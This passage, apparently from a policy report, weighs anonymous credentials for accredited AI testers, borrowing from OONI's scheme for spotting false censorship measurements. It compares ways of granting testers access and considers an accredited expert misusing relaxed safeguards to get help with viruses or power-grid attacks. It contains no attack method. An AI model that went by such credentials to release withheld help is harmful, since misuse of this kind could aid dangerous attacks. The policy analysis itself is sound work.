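The ranges have to be wide enough for many people to share each one. OONI points out that a volunteer could still stand out when she moves from one range to the next. It also considered marking some organisations as trusted, but acknowledged that this would make them less anonymous. That is probably acceptable for groups that already campaign publicly for internet freedom, but may not be for a team of five virus researchers.

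OONI's *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials* explains how OONI could respond to a burst of false data from one network. It could mark new submissions from that network as unverified unless they come from volunteers who joined before a certain date and have at least 1,000 measurements. This is unfair to honest newcomers, so OONI wants to keep such restrictions temporary. It can also ban a pseudonym on one network, but it can't recognise the same person on another, a limitation it accepts to protect its volunteers.

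The date is probably a better safeguard than the count. OONI found one unfamiliar program that reported 200 measurements a minute from China, and at that speed it would reach 1,000 in five minutes. An attacker could still register many copies of the program and wait for them to age. OONI leaves that problem to other measures, such as limits on registration.

OONI also found that odd data often had an innocent cause. Many measurements with the wrong date came from one network in Venezuela, where local partners had set the wrong time zone on their devices. OONI could resolve this because it knew whom to ask. An anonymous contributor who makes the same mistake may never learn why others distrust her data.

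Xynou (2026) announced the design to a mailing list in February, in *New OONI Anonymous Credential System*, and OONI's later assessment describes a system going into production. OONI still has to collect the figures that would show how well the system works, such as the share of measurements it can verify.

An accrediting body for AI testers could use the same method to count the flaw reports that providers have accepted from each tester. A tester could then prove that she had at least three accepted reports without naming herself. This would be a better sign of skill than OONI's count, which rewards persistence rather than accuracy. But few testers would have three accepted reports, so the proof would make her easier to identify.

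### When an accredited person misuses access

The arrangements divide knowledge and power as follows:

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | What the provider learns | Who can end access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise not to punish research | Nobody in advance | The account, and the researcher's case if she appeals | The provider, subject to any appeal |
| Provider's special access | The provider | The person or organisation | The provider |
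| Organisation's API key | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation for one person, the provider for everyone |
| Anonymous accreditation | The accrediting body | That the sender holds an accreditation | The body for one person, the provider for everyone |
| Undercover test | The tester | Nothing, unless it recognises the test | The provider, if it detects abuse |

One could object that the provider should know the identity of anyone who wants help with dangerous viruses or with breaking into a power grid. Otherwise a dishonest expert could use the accreditation to get help that the safeguards withhold from everyone else, and the provider couldn't tell the police whom to look for.

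An accrediting body can check passports, employers and references as well as an AI company can, so it can know who its members are even if the provider doesn't. But if the credential is fully unlinkable, the body can't tell which member sent a request. The sender can be identified only if the scheme includes a way to recover their identity, or if requests go through the organisation's own key and it records who made them. That record would reveal what every tester was working on, so the organisation would have to protect it.

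Suppose an accredited tester asks for help with an attack unrelated to her approved work. The provider refuses and reports the request to the body. The body identifies her, ideally with the agreement of a second party, and asks her for an explanation. It can then suspend her accreditation and go to the police if necessary. If the body does nothing, the provider can reject all its accreditations, which would end access for the other 199 people too.

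That threat gives the body a strong reason to act, but the provider could also use it against a body whose testers embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude the more critical ones. A contract could let the provider suspend a body immediately in an emergency, but require the provider to justify the suspension to an outside reviewer within a few days.

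The objection is convincing when applied to people who want the safeguards relaxed. They receive help that others can't get, and if only five of them work in a field, an anonymous credential would hide little from the provider. The objection is much weaker when applied to someone who tests the ordinary safeguards, because she gets only the answers that any customer could get with the same prompts.
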